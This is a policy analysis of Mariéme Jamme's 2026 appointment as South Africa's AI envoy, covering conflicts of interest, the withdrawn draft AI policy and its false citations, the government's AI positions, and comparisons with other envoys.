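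How much this matters depends on what the department asks her to do. She could advocate for including women and Africans in AI policy without being a specialist in testing AI models or drafting laws, but to advise on the detail of a UN text she would need that expertise or specialists close at hand. On present evidence, Jamme is a strong choice for advocacy and partnerships but unproven as a technical adviser on AI rules.

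### The conflict-of-interest question

A person has a conflict of interest when their private interests could be at odds with their public duty, even if they always put the duty first. Jamme's duties include finding partners for South Africa, and iamtheCODE depends on partners for money, courses and volunteers. The two sets of partners are likely to overlap. The charity's accounts list Microsoft among its backers, for example, and Microsoft was one of the companies on President Ramaphosa's Silicon Valley trip. If such a company asked Jamme for an introduction in Pretoria while considering a donation to iamtheCODE, it might believe the donation would help, whatever she intended.

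In September 2025, about nine months before Summer Davos, iamtheCODE announced that it had signed an agreement with the women's department to expand digital opportunities for young women and girls in South Africa. The simplest explanation for Jamme's appointment is that Chikunga's officials already knew her work and chose someone they trusted. But neither SAnews nor ITWeb mentioned the agreement when reporting the appointment, and its terms aren't public, so it is unclear whether it involves money or gives iamtheCODE any advantage over other training providers.

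A separate concern is that a government Jamme meets as envoy could also become a client of Accur8Global. Thigo's position is a further complication, because Kenya and South Africa may compete for the same technology investment and their envoys now hold senior positions in the same charity.

There is no evidence that Jamme has misused any of these positions, and some of the relevant facts are public because her charity disclosed them. The *IAMTHECODE FOUNDATION* accounts record that she received £26,560 in fees in the year to May 2025, that a relative received £1,150, and that Accur8Global, in which she holds shares, lent the charity £16,250 interest-free. The trustees stated that they had identified, documented and managed all conflicts. The independent examiner raised no concerns, although an examination is less thorough than an audit.

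These safeguards have limits. The Charity Commission's *IAMTHECODE FOUNDATION* entry lists a conflicts policy for trustees, but the policy is meant to protect the charity, not the South African government. After two resignations in the year to May 2025, the accounts named only Jamme and Patrick Taylor as trustees, so Taylor alone would decide any matter in which Jamme had an interest.

The department could publish its 2025 agreement with iamtheCODE and a declaration of Jamme's interests that covers the charity's main funders and any government clients of Accur8Global. Companies would then know about the overlap between her interests and her role as envoy before they met her, and officials could weigh her recommendations with that in mind. Disclosure would be more practical than barring her from dealing with every company that supports iamtheCODE, which would be excessive because those relationships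 are much of what she brings to the role.

She could also keep fundraising for iamtheCODE out of any meeting she attends as envoy. If iamtheCODE sought a South African training contract, Jamme would have to stay out of the government's side of the decision, because disclosure wouldn't be enough. Officials who don't work with her should compare the bids.

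## Which South African position she can represent

The government withdrew its draft AI policy about ten weeks before Jamme's appointment became public, and a new draft isn't due to reach the Cabinet until about March 2027. Ministers and diplomats have made several public statements on AI since the withdrawal, and she can safely repeat a few of them as South Africa's position.

### The country's envoy or the department's

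SAnews published two versions of its story about Jamme's appointment, and they differ on whom she represents. In one, the South African government appoints her as "the country's" special envoy. *DWYPD appoints Mariéme Jamme as AI special envoy* (2026) instead reports that the women's department appointed her as "the department's" special envoy. SAnews last edited that version on 7 July, the day after publication, so the narrower role is probably a correction, though SAnews gave no reason for the change.

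If the edit was a correction, it was incomplete, because both versions describe her as "South Africa's global representative". ITWeb published its report about an hour and a half after the edit and called her the country's envoy.

The narrower title fits the other evidence better, since no minister except Chikunga has publicly endorsed the appointment. With it, Jamme could speak with some confidence about the aims of the women's department, but she would need guidance from the department responsible on anything else. Foreign hosts are unlikely to notice the distinction, because most coverage uses the national title.

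### The withdrawn draft

The Cabinet approved the draft AI policy on 25 March 2026, in a decision it combined with a special sitting on 1 April. Malatsi published the draft on 10 April and gave the public 60 days to comment. Moonstone's *AI policy rewrite begins as department traces source of fake references* gives the fullest account of what followed. The organisation Article One wrote to Malatsi on 24 April about problems in the text. The next day, the news site News24 reported that the reference list included sources that didn't exist. Malatsi withdrew the draft on 26 April.

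He said the failure was more than "a mere technical issue" and that the most likely explanation was that officials had included AI-generated citations without checking them, according to SAnews' *Minister announces withdrawal of draft AI Policy* (2026). The legal withdrawal came later, in a Government Gazette notice dated 12 June that withdrew the draft "in its entirety", two days after the comment period would have closed (ITWeb, 2026).

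Malatsi and his officials explained themselves to Parliament's communications committee on 26 May. The department's director-general, Nonkqubela Jordan-Dyani, traced the false references to a document from Chile that officials had translated from Spanish, but when the committee's chairperson pressed her, she wouldn't confirm this because the investigation was still under way. She also said that two officials had acknowledged the use of ChatGPT in editing the draft, which nobody had disclosed at the time. The department suspended both as a precaution. Moonstone and ITWeb both reported two suspensions, though a headline on the news site TechCentral referred to "two more" suspended officials, which could mean a higher total.

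Reports also differ on how many references were false. News24 found at least six among 67, or about 9%. The law firm DLA Piper gave a figure of "at least 10%" in *The Withdrawal of South Africa’s Draft Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026), which would require seven of the 67. But the firm was counting "references to academic sources", and the draft also cites other material, such as an OECD web page. If 60 or fewer of the references were academic, six false ones would be at least 10% of them. The firm may also have rounded up. The communications department has acknowledged as many as six, so "at least six of 67" is the better figure to use.

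The draft's proposals may still be sound despite its false citations. Malatsi told the committee that much of the content hadn't faced significant challenge, according to Reuters' *South Africa targets January 2027 for revised AI policy after earlier withdrawal* (2026). But the false citations leave some claims unsupported, and an envoy who quoted the draft abroad would invite questions about how the government wrote it.

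### The replacement

Benjamin Rosman, who heads an AI institute at the University of the Witwatersrand in Johannesburg, chairs Malatsi's seven-member expert review panel. The other members are Vukosi Marivate, Alison Gillwald, Heather Irvine, Tshepo Feela, Jabu Mtsweni and Lufuno Tshikalange. The panel checks the evidence and references, challenges the policy positions and recommends changes in writing, while the department's officials do the drafting.

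The panel's members are unpaid outside advisers, as Jamme is, but they have a published task, and the department says it required them to declare conflicts of interest. The women's department could easily have asked its envoy to do the same.

In May the communications department planned to finish the redraft in September, take it to the Cabinet in November and December, and publish it for comment in January 2027. By September that plan had slipped, and Malatsi was promising a new draft by March, as Schutters (2026) reported in *Hallucination-free (hopefully)*. In late October, van Rooyen (2026) reported in *South Africa's AI policy team is racing a 30 November deadline* that the redraft should reach the Cabinet by March 2027, with public comment only afterwards. The text will stay unpublished until the Cabinet approves it for comment, according to Whitehead (2026) in *South Africans Won’t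 See Redrafted AI Policy Before March 2027, Official Says*.

The redraft therefore almost certainly missed the department's original target of reaching the Cabinet in November 2026, and no report suggests otherwise. TechCentral's *Officials leave MPs in the dark on South Africa's AI policy* (2026) reports that late that month, the officials rewriting it told MPs they had no mandate to brief them. The committee was also considering a proposal for a dedicated AI Act, so even the choice between a policy and a law is open.

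The department still aims to finalise the policy in the 2026/27 financial year, which ends on 31 March, but that looks unrealistic. If the Cabinet approved the redraft on 31 March and the department published it as quickly as it did in 2026, it would appear around 9 April. Another 60-day comment period would end in early June, and officials would still have to revise the text and return it to the Cabinet. Jamme will probably have to work without a final policy for at least her first year.

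### What the draft proposed

The withdrawn draft is still the most detailed public record of what the government was considering, but it was tentative even before the scandal. The Department of Communications and Digital Technologies' *Draft South Africa National Artificial Intelligence (AI) Policy* (2026) describes itself as a "point of departure" and an indication of "current thinking", rather than South Africa's final approach. Officials based it on an August 2024 policy framework, 32 submissions on that framework and consultations within government.

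On international engagement, the draft tied South Africa to existing agreements and strategies, including the African Union's Continental AI Strategy, the OECD's AI principles and UNESCO's recommendation on AI ethics. One of the draft's six pillars combined protecting indigenous heritage with aligning to global standards. The draft also aimed to make South Africa the leader in AI adoption in Africa and to strengthen its place in global debates about the technology.

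The document emphasised inclusion throughout. It warned that without a coherent policy, AI could widen the digital divide and deepen inequality. It proposed teaching AI at every level from primary school to university, and building AI hubs and supercomputing facilities that start-ups and small firms could use. It also called for fair access to AI and ways for people to challenge decisions made with it. Jamme could easily endorse most of this, because it overlaps with her own work and with Chikunga's portfolio.

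The institutional plans were more contentious. TechCentral counted seven new institutions in the draft. Its report and DLA Piper's summary together name six of them:

- a National AI Commission
- an AI Ethics Board
- an AI Regulatory Authority
- an AI Ombudsperson, to handle complaints
- an AI Insurance Superfund, to compensate people when it was unclear who was liable for harm
- a National AI Safety Institute

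DLA Piper questioned who would pay for the superfund and how the new bodies would monitor and enforce compliance at scale. The redraft could drop or merge several of these bodies. South Africa hasn't decided whether it will have an AI regulator, so Jamme couldn't accurately tell a foreign government that it will or won't.

Some other African governments could answer such questions more easily. DLA Piper lists Egypt, Rwanda, Mauritius and Zambia among the countries that have adopted national AI policies. Their policies weaken South Africa's claim to lead the continent on AI governance, but South Africa can still argue for African representation.

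### What the government has said without a policy

Ambassador Nkosi's call in September 2026 for a global AI framework is the clearest foreign-policy statement so far. He warned that AI without guardrails could have "a devastating impact" and mentioned "uncontrolled models and some rogue behaviour by AI systems", Molobela reported. He linked the issue to South Africa's wider foreign policy, which includes narrowing the gap between developed and developing countries. He didn't say South Africa wanted AI development to slow down, so Jamme shouldn't present that as the country's position.

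President Ramaphosa has put more weight on investment. On 1 July, three days before the women's department issued its statement about Jamme, he spoke at the first Google Cloud Summit in Africa. He said Africa intended "not merely to participate" in an economy powered by cloud computing and AI but to help shape it (*Google Cloud Summit*, 2026). He promoted South Africa as the home of about 70% of the continent's capacity in hyperscale data centres, the very large facilities that cloud companies use.

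Ramaphosa made a similar pitch to investors in San Jose, California, in November. He wanted a partnership that would benefit both sides, and told them his delegation hadn't come "simply to ask what Silicon Valley can do for South Africa" (*South African AI opportunity conference*).

By the end of the trip, his demand for practical initiatives had become a national AI action plan, which the government must produce within 90 days. Mzekandaba (2026), in *President gives govt 90 days to develop AI action plan*, set out its four priorities:

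1. Use AI to improve public services, including education and healthcare.
2. Attract investment in data centres and computing infrastructure, and eventually export computing services.
3. Build South Africa's own AI capabilities and widen access to advanced technology.
4. Prepare for risks and disruption through cybersecurity, regulatory safeguards and retraining, without deepening inequality.

A small team led by the Presidency, including people from business and universities, will coordinate the work. Ramaphosa wants to outline the programme in his State of the Nation Address in February 2027. The 90 days from his return also end in the second half of February, so the action plan should appear before the redrafted policy reaches the Cabinet. Mzekandaba found it unclear how the plan and the policy would fit together. The plan may soon be more useful to an envoy than the policy, because it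 should contain specific projects and have the president's backing.

The government's position between the United States and China is more delicate. South Africa is a founding member of the China-led World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organisation (Waico). It hasn't signed Pax Silica, an American declaration on securing the supply of chips, minerals and energy for AI. TechCentral reported that the declaration had 24 signatories by August 2026, none of them African.

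Malatsi told the site that South Africa "is not choosing sides" and that Waico carries no binding commitments. He indicated that Washington hadn't asked South Africa to join Pax Silica, and said the government would judge any such request on its merits. Neutrality may be hard to maintain. An American official told Reuters that countries couldn't have it both ways, and those outside the pact may lose access to investment and advanced chips. South Africa does have some bargaining power, since it mines roughly 70% of the world's platinum. A casual remark from an envoy about either bloc could therefore cause serious trouble.

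Four points are firm enough for Jamme to repeat:

- South Africa wants governments to develop a global framework for AI through the United Nations.
- It wants African countries to help shape AI and its rules, and not only to use technology from elsewhere.
- It wants AI to reduce inequality, or at least not to deepen it, and to include people whom earlier technologies left out.
- It welcomes investment in AI infrastructure and skills.

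The second and third points are the safest, because Ramaphosa, the women's department and the withdrawn policy have all made some version of them. The UN framework rests mainly on Nkosi's statements, but he speaks for the country there. The fourth point has the president's authority, but no terms for investors have been published yet.

Neutrality between the American and Chinese blocs is also official policy, but Jamme would do better to quote Malatsi's words than to explain them. The government has no settled position for her to repeat on an AI Act, the new institutions or what a global framework should require of companies.

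### Who else speaks for South Africa on AI

Several people already speak for the country on parts of the subject, and their roles overlap.

| Speaker | Main subject | Where they have raised AI |
|---|---|---|
| President Ramaphosa | Investment and the action plan | Google Cloud Summit, July 2026; Silicon Valley, November 2026 |
| Communications minister Malatsi | The AI policy; neutrality between blocs | Parliament, May 2026; replies to TechCentral, August 2026 |
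| Deputy communications minister Gungubele | AI, cybersecurity and digital skills | Singapore, April 2026 |
| Science minister Nzimande | Research and the Global Digital Compact | Meeting with the UN technology envoy, April 2025 |
| Ambassador Nkosi and the UN mission | Global AI governance | UN General Assembly, September 2026 |
| The foreign ministry | Diplomatic messages and treaties | Embassies and missions |
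| Minister Chikunga | Women, young people and persons with disabilities | BRICS youth summit, April 2026 |

Nzimande's role shows how the work is divided. When he met the UN envoy, he described his department's AI research centre and research chairs. That research supports a digital economy plan that Malatsi's department is responsible for, according to SAnews' *Nzimande, UN Secretary-General’s Envoy on Technology meet on Global Digital Compact* (2025). A foreign official wanting to discuss the Global Digital Compact could reasonably approach Nzimande, Malatsi or the UN mission.

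The government hasn't always made clear who leads. When TechCentral asked Malatsi which department was in charge of South Africa's position on Pax Silica, he said only that the government would consider a request "at the appropriate level". The Presidency-led team may bring more order, since Ramaphosa wants it to have authority to coordinate across government. Its membership isn't public, nor is any role Jamme may have in it.

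Vukosi Marivate doesn't belong on this list, although he may be the South African AI expert whom foreign officials meet most often at the UN. He sits on the UN's scientific panel on AI as an independent expert, so he doesn't speak for the government there. He also belongs to Malatsi's review panel, where he advises on the policy but doesn't write or announce it. He probably knows more about the redraft than Jamme, who has no known access to it, but unlike her, he has no mandate to represent South Africa.

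### Jamme's activity since July

No public record has surfaced of Jamme acting as South Africa's envoy between the announcement and early December 2026, whether in speeches, meetings with governments, published advice or partnerships. Her charity's work may have continued, but it would count as work for South Africa only if she did it as envoy.

Two large meetings in Geneva gave Jamme an early opportunity to represent South Africa. The first UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance brought together leaders from more than 160 countries for two days and ended on 7 July. The AI for Good Global Summit, which the UN's telecommunications agency organises, followed on 8 July (Bogdan-Martin, 2026, *Together for AI for Good*). SAnews reported Jamme's appointment on the day the dialogue opened. She sits on one of the telecommunications agency's advisory boards, so she would have known some of the organisers,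 but there is no sign that she attended either meeting for South Africa. The department had issued its statement only two days before the dialogue began, which left little time to add her to a delegation.

She had more notice of the General Assembly in September, where Nkosi spoke about AI, and of the Silicon Valley trip in November, which Ramaphosa led. Neither Nkosi nor Ramaphosa is known to have mentioned her. The silence is weaker evidence here, because about 300 people travelled with Ramaphosa and one of them could easily go unreported. She may also have held private meetings, since a part-time adviser might spend months making introductions that nobody announces.

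Five months is also a short time for an honorary role. But her mandate is largely public advocacy, and those months included a UN dialogue on her subject and a presidential trip to meet technology companies and investors. If she played a significant part in either, the women's department had good reason to publicise it. She has most likely done little as envoy so far, or has worked mainly in private.

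### Filling a gap or adding a voice

The case for having an envoy during the redraft is that governments are negotiating about AI now and companies are deciding where to build data centres. Nkosi's agenda at the General Assembly also included peace and security, climate change, UN reform and the choice of a new Secretary-General, which leaves him limited time for AI. Malatsi's department is short of expertise. When MPs discussed whether the government had the capability to lead policy in such a fast-moving field, he replied, "The truth of the matter is we don't." A well-connected envoy could keep South Africa involved and report on other governments' plans.

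However, South Africa lacks decisions on AI regulation and institutions, not people to speak about AI, and an envoy can't make those decisions. Until the redrafted policy appears, Jamme can either repeat what Ramaphosa and Nkosi have already said with more authority, or improvise and risk contradicting it. She may not even know which way the policy is heading, because officials who had no mandate to brief Parliament are unlikely to have briefed another department's honorary adviser.

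The second argument is stronger on AI regulation and the rivalry between the United States and China, where a new representative adds risk and can contribute little until the Cabinet decides. Digital inclusion is different because the government has been consistent about it, and Chikunga is the only minister in the table whose main subject is the people it concerns. Ramaphosa and Nkosi mention inequality, but they have many other subjects to cover. Jamme could press for girls' training or accessible technology at meetings where South Africa would otherwise talk mostly about data centres and guardrails.

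A place on the Presidency's action-plan team would strengthen her position, because she would hear about decisions before she spoke about them. More simply, the communications department and the foreign ministry could give her a page of agreed positions and update it when the action plan appears in February.

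## How similar envoys have fared

Before Jamme, South Africa appointed special envoys to repair relations with the United States and to attract investment. Denmark, Kenya and the United Nations have had technology envoys for several years. These posts differ in who appoints the envoy, whether the envoy is paid, what staff the envoy has, where the post is based and how narrow the brief is.

### Mcebisi Jonas and the United States

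Jonas started with far more authority than Jamme has. President Ramaphosa appointed Jonas, a former deputy finance minister, in April 2025, a month after the US expelled Ambassador Rasool for describing Donald Trump and his supporters as part of a "supremacist" movement. According to Mokgobu's *Jonas the right person to strengthen US-SA ties*, the Presidency said Jonas would represent Ramaphosa directly and speed up high-level contact but wouldn't replace an ambassador. Neither Ramaphosa nor Jonas mentioned pay, staff or a budget in his statement, and Jonas warned that there were "no quick fixes".

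The appointment soon ran into trouble because Jonas had made highly critical comments about Trump. Jonas did not attend when Ramaphosa met Trump in Washington that May. The Presidency said that he had asked not to go, had helped to prepare for the meeting and "holds a valid visa" (SAnews, *Special Envoy's absence had no bearing on official programme*, 2025). It also said it had amended "initial interpretations of procedural matters", which suggests that someone in government had first given a different account of the visa.

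In July the Democratic Alliance (DA), which belongs to the governing coalition but opposed the appointment, published its own version. Emma Powell, the party's spokesperson on international relations, made three claims in *United States denies Jonas visa, rejects credentials* (Powell, 2025):

- The US had denied Jonas a diplomatic visa in May.
- It had formally rejected his credentials and told the Presidency that it wouldn't recognise him as South Africa's official interlocutor.
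- It had advised the government several times to choose someone else.

Her statement didn't cite a document or name an American official.

The Presidency called the DA's claims disinformation. In *Presidency condemns DA harassment of Presidential Envoy, Mcebisi Jonas*, it said that special envoys don't present credentials as heads of mission do. It added that Jonas had helped the trade department develop its proposals to the US and was assisting the foreign ministry, and that Ramaphosa hadn't needed him to visit on urgent business. The reply didn't address the visa, and Bloomberg's *Jonas sidelined in talks to reset relations with US* (2025) reports that the US State Department wouldn't comment because visa records are confidential.

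The two accounts of the visa could both be true. A traveller can hold an ordinary visa and still be refused a diplomatic one, so the Presidency may have been right that Jonas had a valid visa and Powell right about the refusal. The Presidency also had a fair procedural point about credentials, but it doesn't settle much, because a government can decline to deal with an envoy even if there are no papers to reject.

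Three months after his appointment as special envoy to the US, Jonas hadn't visited the country or met any high-level American official, Bloomberg reported. Foreign minister Lamola later confirmed to Parliament that Jonas had "yet to travel to the US for official business", according to Daily Investor's *South Africa’s special envoy to the US, Mcebisi Jonas*. His role had also shrunk from leading negotiations to assisting the two departments that led them.

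No announcement has surfaced that Jonas's appointment has ended. The new ambassador, Roelf Meyer, arrived in Washington on 24 July 2026. *Ambassador Roelf Meyer’s plans for mending the fractured SA-US relationship* (Fabricius, 2026) describes his task as rebuilding trust, expanding trade and encouraging investment, which is largely what Ramaphosa had asked Jonas to do. Meyer had visited Washington in late 2025 on what he called a "scoping exercise", and came away believing that South Africa still had friends in both American parties.

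In September 2026, Jonas opened a financial technology conference in Johannesburg. Mzekandaba's *MTN chairman outlines Africa’s next financial frontier* (2026), which reported his speech, identified him only as MTN's chairman. His work as envoy has most likely lapsed.

Choosing an envoy over an ambassador may have made the problem worse. Washington would have had to accept an ambassador in advance, so it would probably have raised any objection in private, whereas the dispute over Jonas took place in public.

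### The investment envoys of 2018

Ramaphosa gave his investment envoys a clearer target. In his *Statement by President Cyril Ramaphosa on launch of new investment drive* (2018), he said the government wanted at least US$100 billion in new investment over five years, and named four people to help find it:

- Trevor Manuel, a former finance minister
- Mcebisi Jonas
- Phumzile Langeni, executive chairperson of the Afropulse Group
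- Jacko Maree, chairman of the insurer Liberty and former chief executive of Standard Bank

The president asked the envoys to spend the next few months meeting investors at home and in the main financial centres abroad, ahead of an investment conference later that year. A major part of the job was to find investors elsewhere in Africa. According to BusinessLIVE's *Manuel, Jonas among those picked for president’s A-team to revitalise investment* (2018), the envoys reported directly to the president, and his economic adviser, Trudi Makhaya, coordinated their work.

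In November 2019, Ramaphosa added three envoys with narrower briefs: Jeff Radebe for oil and gas, and Derek Hanekom and Elizabeth Thabethe for tourism. The Presidency also set up an Investment and Infrastructure Office, whose tasks included tracking the projects promised at the conference and dealing with obstacles to them. The original envoys had therefore worked for about a year and a half before the investment drive had a dedicated office.

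Companies pledged roughly R1.5 trillion, more than the target of US$100 billion (about R1.2 trillion in April 2018). But only R634 billion of that, just under 42%, had reached the economy by March 2026, according to TimesLIVE's *South Africa wins record investment pledges, but delivery gap persists* (2026). That was only about half the original target, almost three years after the deadline.

For comparison, TimesLIVE cited the consultancy McKinsey's finding that companies typically carry out 60% to 80% of the foreign direct investment they announce worldwide. The comparison is inexact because the South African pledges include domestic companies. Recent pledges don't explain the gap, because the R1.5 trillion must exclude the R889.8 billion pledged at a conference in March 2026. Otherwise, all the earlier conferences together would have raised about R610 billion, which is less than companies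 had already invested.

Ramaphosa's defence is that large projects take years. In *Investment conferences are turning commitments into jobs*, a Presidency newsletter, he listed projects that had gone ahead, including R4.2 billion from BMW to electrify its Rosslyn plant, R500 million from the packaging company Tetra Pak to upgrade a factory, and a R2.8 billion pledge that led to the Platreef mine.

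These projects are real, but it is hard to say what the envoys contributed to them. BMW and Tetra Pak already had factories in South Africa and might have upgraded them anyway. About two-thirds of the R415 billion that companies pledged at the 2026 conference came from firms headquartered in the country, including R21.8 billion from MTN, which Jonas chairs. The envoys' brief covered domestic investors too, but a company expanding at home needs an introduction less than one arriving from abroad.

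National investment figures don't support the case for the envoys either. Investment in buildings, machinery and infrastructure had fallen to about 19% of GDP when Ramaphosa launched the drive, and was around 14% by 2026. Foreign direct investment into the country has declined every year since 2022, and in 2025 more left than arrived. Blaming the seven envoys for this would be unfair, since TimesLIVE attributed the country's weak growth to policy uncertainty, corruption and dilapidated infrastructure. But if those problems are large enough to hide the envoys' successes, the pledges don't prove that they succeeded.

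The most believable claim is a smaller one the Presidency made in 2019, that the envoys had solved problems for individual companies and addressed investors' concerns about policy. An envoy with access to the president could plausibly speed up a delayed permit. However, the Presidency didn't name a company or describe a case in its statement.

The envoys seem to have gradually dropped out of the investment drive, though its conferences continued. In April 2025, Ramaphosa wrote of Jonas's investment role in the past tense. A year later, Alistair Ruiters, the president's special adviser on investment promotion, discussed the results with Reuters. It is unclear whether any of the envoys still serves. Ruiters argued that reforms needed institutions that would outlast any president, and the envoys' work may need them too.

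### Denmark and Kenya

Denmark's foreign ministry created the post of technology ambassador in 2017 because it thought the largest technology companies had become as influential as many countries. The first holder, Casper Klynge, was a career diplomat who worked from Silicon Valley, with colleagues in Copenhagen and Beijing. His job was to deal with companies much as other ambassadors deal with governments. He was paid a salary, had a staff and reported to the ministry.

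One product of this work is Tech for Democracy, an initiative the foreign ministry launched in 2021. It led to the Copenhagen Pledge, in which governments, companies and campaign groups promised to make technology support democracy and human rights. The pledge is voluntary, so it is better evidence that Denmark can bring these groups together than that companies have changed their behaviour.

The main criticism is that Klynge left in early 2020 to run European government affairs at Microsoft, one of the companies he had been dealing with for Denmark. Nothing suggests that he did anything improper, but a company may gain a lot by hiring someone who knows how a government prepares for its meetings. Anne Marie Engtoft Meldgaard took over his Danish post in 2020 and still held it in 2025, though her position in 2026 is unconfirmed.

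Philip Thigo, Kenya's technology envoy, is the closest African parallel to Jamme. He works in President William Ruto's office. His brief covers technology, including AI, and he represents Kenya in international discussions about it. Much less is public about his staff and budget than about those of Denmark's envoy.

The best example of a result is Kenya's membership in the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, a group of governments that cooperate on testing advanced AI. Kenya was the only African member when the network launched in November 2024. Thigo's exact part in this is hard to establish, since ministries and foreign partners were also involved. Kenya joined before it had a safety institute of its own, so membership let it take part in discussions but gave it little capacity to test models.

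Kenya joined the International Network of AI Safety Institutes at its launch in November 2024, four months before publishing its national AI strategy. A country can evidently gain a place in an international body before it has settled its own policy. This is encouraging for Jamme, although Kenya's technology envoy, Philip Thigo, had the support of the president's office.

Thigo, who was still Kenya's envoy in 2026, holds a position with the same weakness as Jamme's. Kenya's information ministry is responsible for the country's AI strategy, so a foreign official may not know whether to approach him or the ministry.

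### The UN envoy and his office

Amandeep Gill, an Indian diplomat, became the UN Secretary-General's envoy on technology in 2022. He holds the rank of under-secretary-general, one of the most senior in the organisation. His job is to coordinate the UN's work on digital technology and help governments reach agreement. At the start of 2025 his office became a permanent part of the UN secretariat as the Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies.

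The office mattered even before it was permanent. The UN put its first technology envoy on leave days into the job in early 2021, and an acting head ran the office until Gill arrived. Preparations for what became the Global Digital Compact continued in the meantime, though they would probably have stopped if the envoy had worked alone.

Governments adopted the compact in September 2024. It called for a scientific panel on AI and a global dialogue on AI governance, and both now exist. They are the strongest results in any of the cases because they are institutions that other people can use. Gill's office can claim credit for preparing and supporting the compact, but governments negotiated it and decided to adopt it.

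In July 2024 a group of internet pioneers, including Vint Cerf and Tim Berners-Lee, wrote to the Secretary-General and Gill to criticize the compact. They worried that the drafts would give governments more central control over the internet and that engineers had too little say in the process.

Gill's influence also depends on what large states will accept. In September 2025 the US rejected a proposed declaration by G20 digital ministers in Cape Town, so South Africa, as host, issued a chair's declaration that didn't bind the group. Research ICT Africa's *A networked approach to capacity building* describes a meeting with African researchers at which Gill argued for shared datasets and common ways of measuring progress. The article calls the UN a "supportive facilitator", which realistically describes what an envoy can do when a powerful government disagrees.

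Gill's office should continue into 2027, but his own position is less certain. Secretary-General António Guterres leaves at the end of December 2026, and his successor may want a different envoy.

### Jamme's post beside the others

| Post | Appointed by | Pay | Base and staff | Brief | Clearest result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jonas, 2025 | President | Not published | Worked with two ministries; no staff announced | Relations with one country | None published |
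| Investment envoys, 2018 | President | Not published | Presidency; an adviser coordinated them | Investment, with a numerical target | R634 billion invested; the envoys' share is unknown |
| Denmark's technology ambassador | Foreign ministry | Salaried | Staff in three cities | Technology companies and policy | Tech for Democracy |
| Kenya's technology envoy | President | Unclear | President's office; staff unclear | Technology in general | Membership of the AI safety network |
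| UN technology envoy | Secretary-General | Salaried | Permanent office | Digital and emerging technology | Global Digital Compact |
| Jamme, 2026 | Women's department | Honorary | No staff announced | Six areas, from diplomacy to skills | None known |

The most plausible reason some of these posts lasted is that they had staff. Denmark and the UN each lost their first envoy, but the work continued because other people were already doing it. Jamme has no known staff in government. If she left, her contacts would probably go with her unless an official had been keeping records and following up on her meetings.

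Jonas's difficulties came mainly from depending on one government. Once it became doubtful that Washington would receive him, he had nowhere else to do the job. Jamme's brief protects her from this, since she can turn to another government, company or forum if one isn't interested. But nobody in particular is expecting her. American officials had at least some reason to talk to Jonas about trade, whereas a technology company can ignore an honorary envoy without consequence.

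Jonas and the investment envoys had a president's backing, which was clearly not enough for them to succeed. Such backing may still be necessary for some tasks. Jamme is the only envoy in the table without known support from a head of government, a foreign ministry or the head of an international organisation, but it is too early to treat her lack of visible results as evidence about whether such support is necessary.

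The effect of pay is even harder to isolate. The two posts known to be salaried also have staff, permanent offices and full-time envoys, so any of these could explain their better results. Denmark and the UN may also have done well because they cared about the subject from the start, which would explain both their spending and their effort. If so, paying Jamme a salary alone would probably change little.

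A narrow brief doesn't reliably predict success either. Jonas had the narrowest brief and achieved the least in public, while Gill's is very broad. But a narrow brief makes an envoy easier to judge, as the investment target did. Without that target, a reader in 2026 could only have said that the president thought his envoys were useful.

Jamme's post is smaller and costs less than the Danish and UN ones, so she can't reasonably be expected to produce a new institution or a global agreement. Thigo's record is a fairer comparison, though she starts with less support than Thigo had. A realistic early success would be one introduction that leads to a funded training programme, or a place for South Africa in a discussion it would otherwise have missed.

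## How to check whether the appointment achieves its aims

The women's department gave Jamme no public targets, but its statement contains three aims. The department wants Africa to play a larger part in making international AI rules, and it wants women, young people and persons with disabilities to participate fully in the digital economy. Chikunga also expects Jamme to help build partnerships that "create opportunities for all", according to SAnews. South Africa was already working on all three before July 2026, so a fair check has to separate what Jamme adds from what would have happened without her.

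### A larger African part in AI rules

The case for this aim is that AI products cross borders, while a small group of mostly rich countries has led the work on rules for them. The best-known evidence comes from *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024), a report by the UN High-level Advisory Body on AI. The report examined seven prominent initiatives outside the UN, including the OECD's AI principles and the Bletchley Declaration on AI safety, and found that 118 of the UN's 193 member states had joined none of them. Those 118 included 48 of the 54 countries in the African group and none of the 29 in the Western European and Others group.

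These figures are a poor baseline for South Africa itself. One of the seven initiatives was the G20's 2019 AI principles, so South Africa, as a G20 member, was among the six African countries involved in at least one. The figures are also out of date, because the UN has since created two bodies open to all its members.

In August 2025, the UN General Assembly set up the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which reviews research on AI's opportunities and risks, and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which brings governments together once a year. The Global Network Initiative's *The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* notes that more than half of the written suggestions for the first Dialogue, in July 2026, came from Asia and Africa.

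Africans also hold a substantial share of the panel's seats. The United Nations' *Panel Members* lists eight of the 40 members under African countries. That is 20%, while African states make up 28% of the UN's membership. At least four of the eight hold posts at universities in Europe or North America. Members serve as individuals, so a seat doesn't give their government a vote.

African countries therefore have less trouble getting into international discussions of AI than they did in 2024, and Jamme had nothing to do with the change. South Africa also had its own place before her appointment. In a speech in the Eastern Cape during the country's 2025 G20 presidency, Malatsi welcomed the G20's AI task force (Malatsi, in *Second meeting of the Digital Economy Working Group*). In February 2026, the government congratulated Vukosi Marivate on his nomination to the UN panel (SAnews, *Government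 congratulates Prof Marivate*, 2026). Jamme could still influence what these bodies decide.

A sceptic would say that the UN's Dialogue and panel on AI decide very little. The Dialogue can't make binding rules, and the United States, home to many of the leading AI companies, opposes it. When the General Assembly appointed the panel by 117 votes to 2, the American representative called both bodies a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence", according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*.

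Research ICT Africa's *Understanding the AI Governance Dialogue and what it means for Africans* (2026) argues that the Dialogue can set the agenda and develop norms, meaning shared expectations of how states should behave, which may later lead to UN resolutions. But it says Africa will benefit only if its delegations coordinate a position based on the African Union's AI strategy and its governments build oversight bodies at home. Otherwise, they will keep negotiating one by one with much stronger powers.

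That reply is reasonable, but it makes Jamme's influence harder to detect. The co-chairs' summary of the first Dialogue, in the UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, has four areas of "emerging convergence", which cover AI's promise for development, the divides between countries, human rights and the need for cooperation. Almost any delegation could claim to have inspired them. The most useful point for Africa is that countries need the capacity to develop and govern AI, not just access to it. Many developing countries wanted that, so no single envoy could claim credit for it.

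A result would have to be more specific:

- **A text.** South Africa submits a proposal that Jamme helped to write, and recognisable wording from it appears in the outcome of a later meeting.
- **A seat.** A South African or another African joins a body after Jamme has lobbied for it. The scientific panel is an unlikely place for this, because its members' terms run until 11 February 2029.
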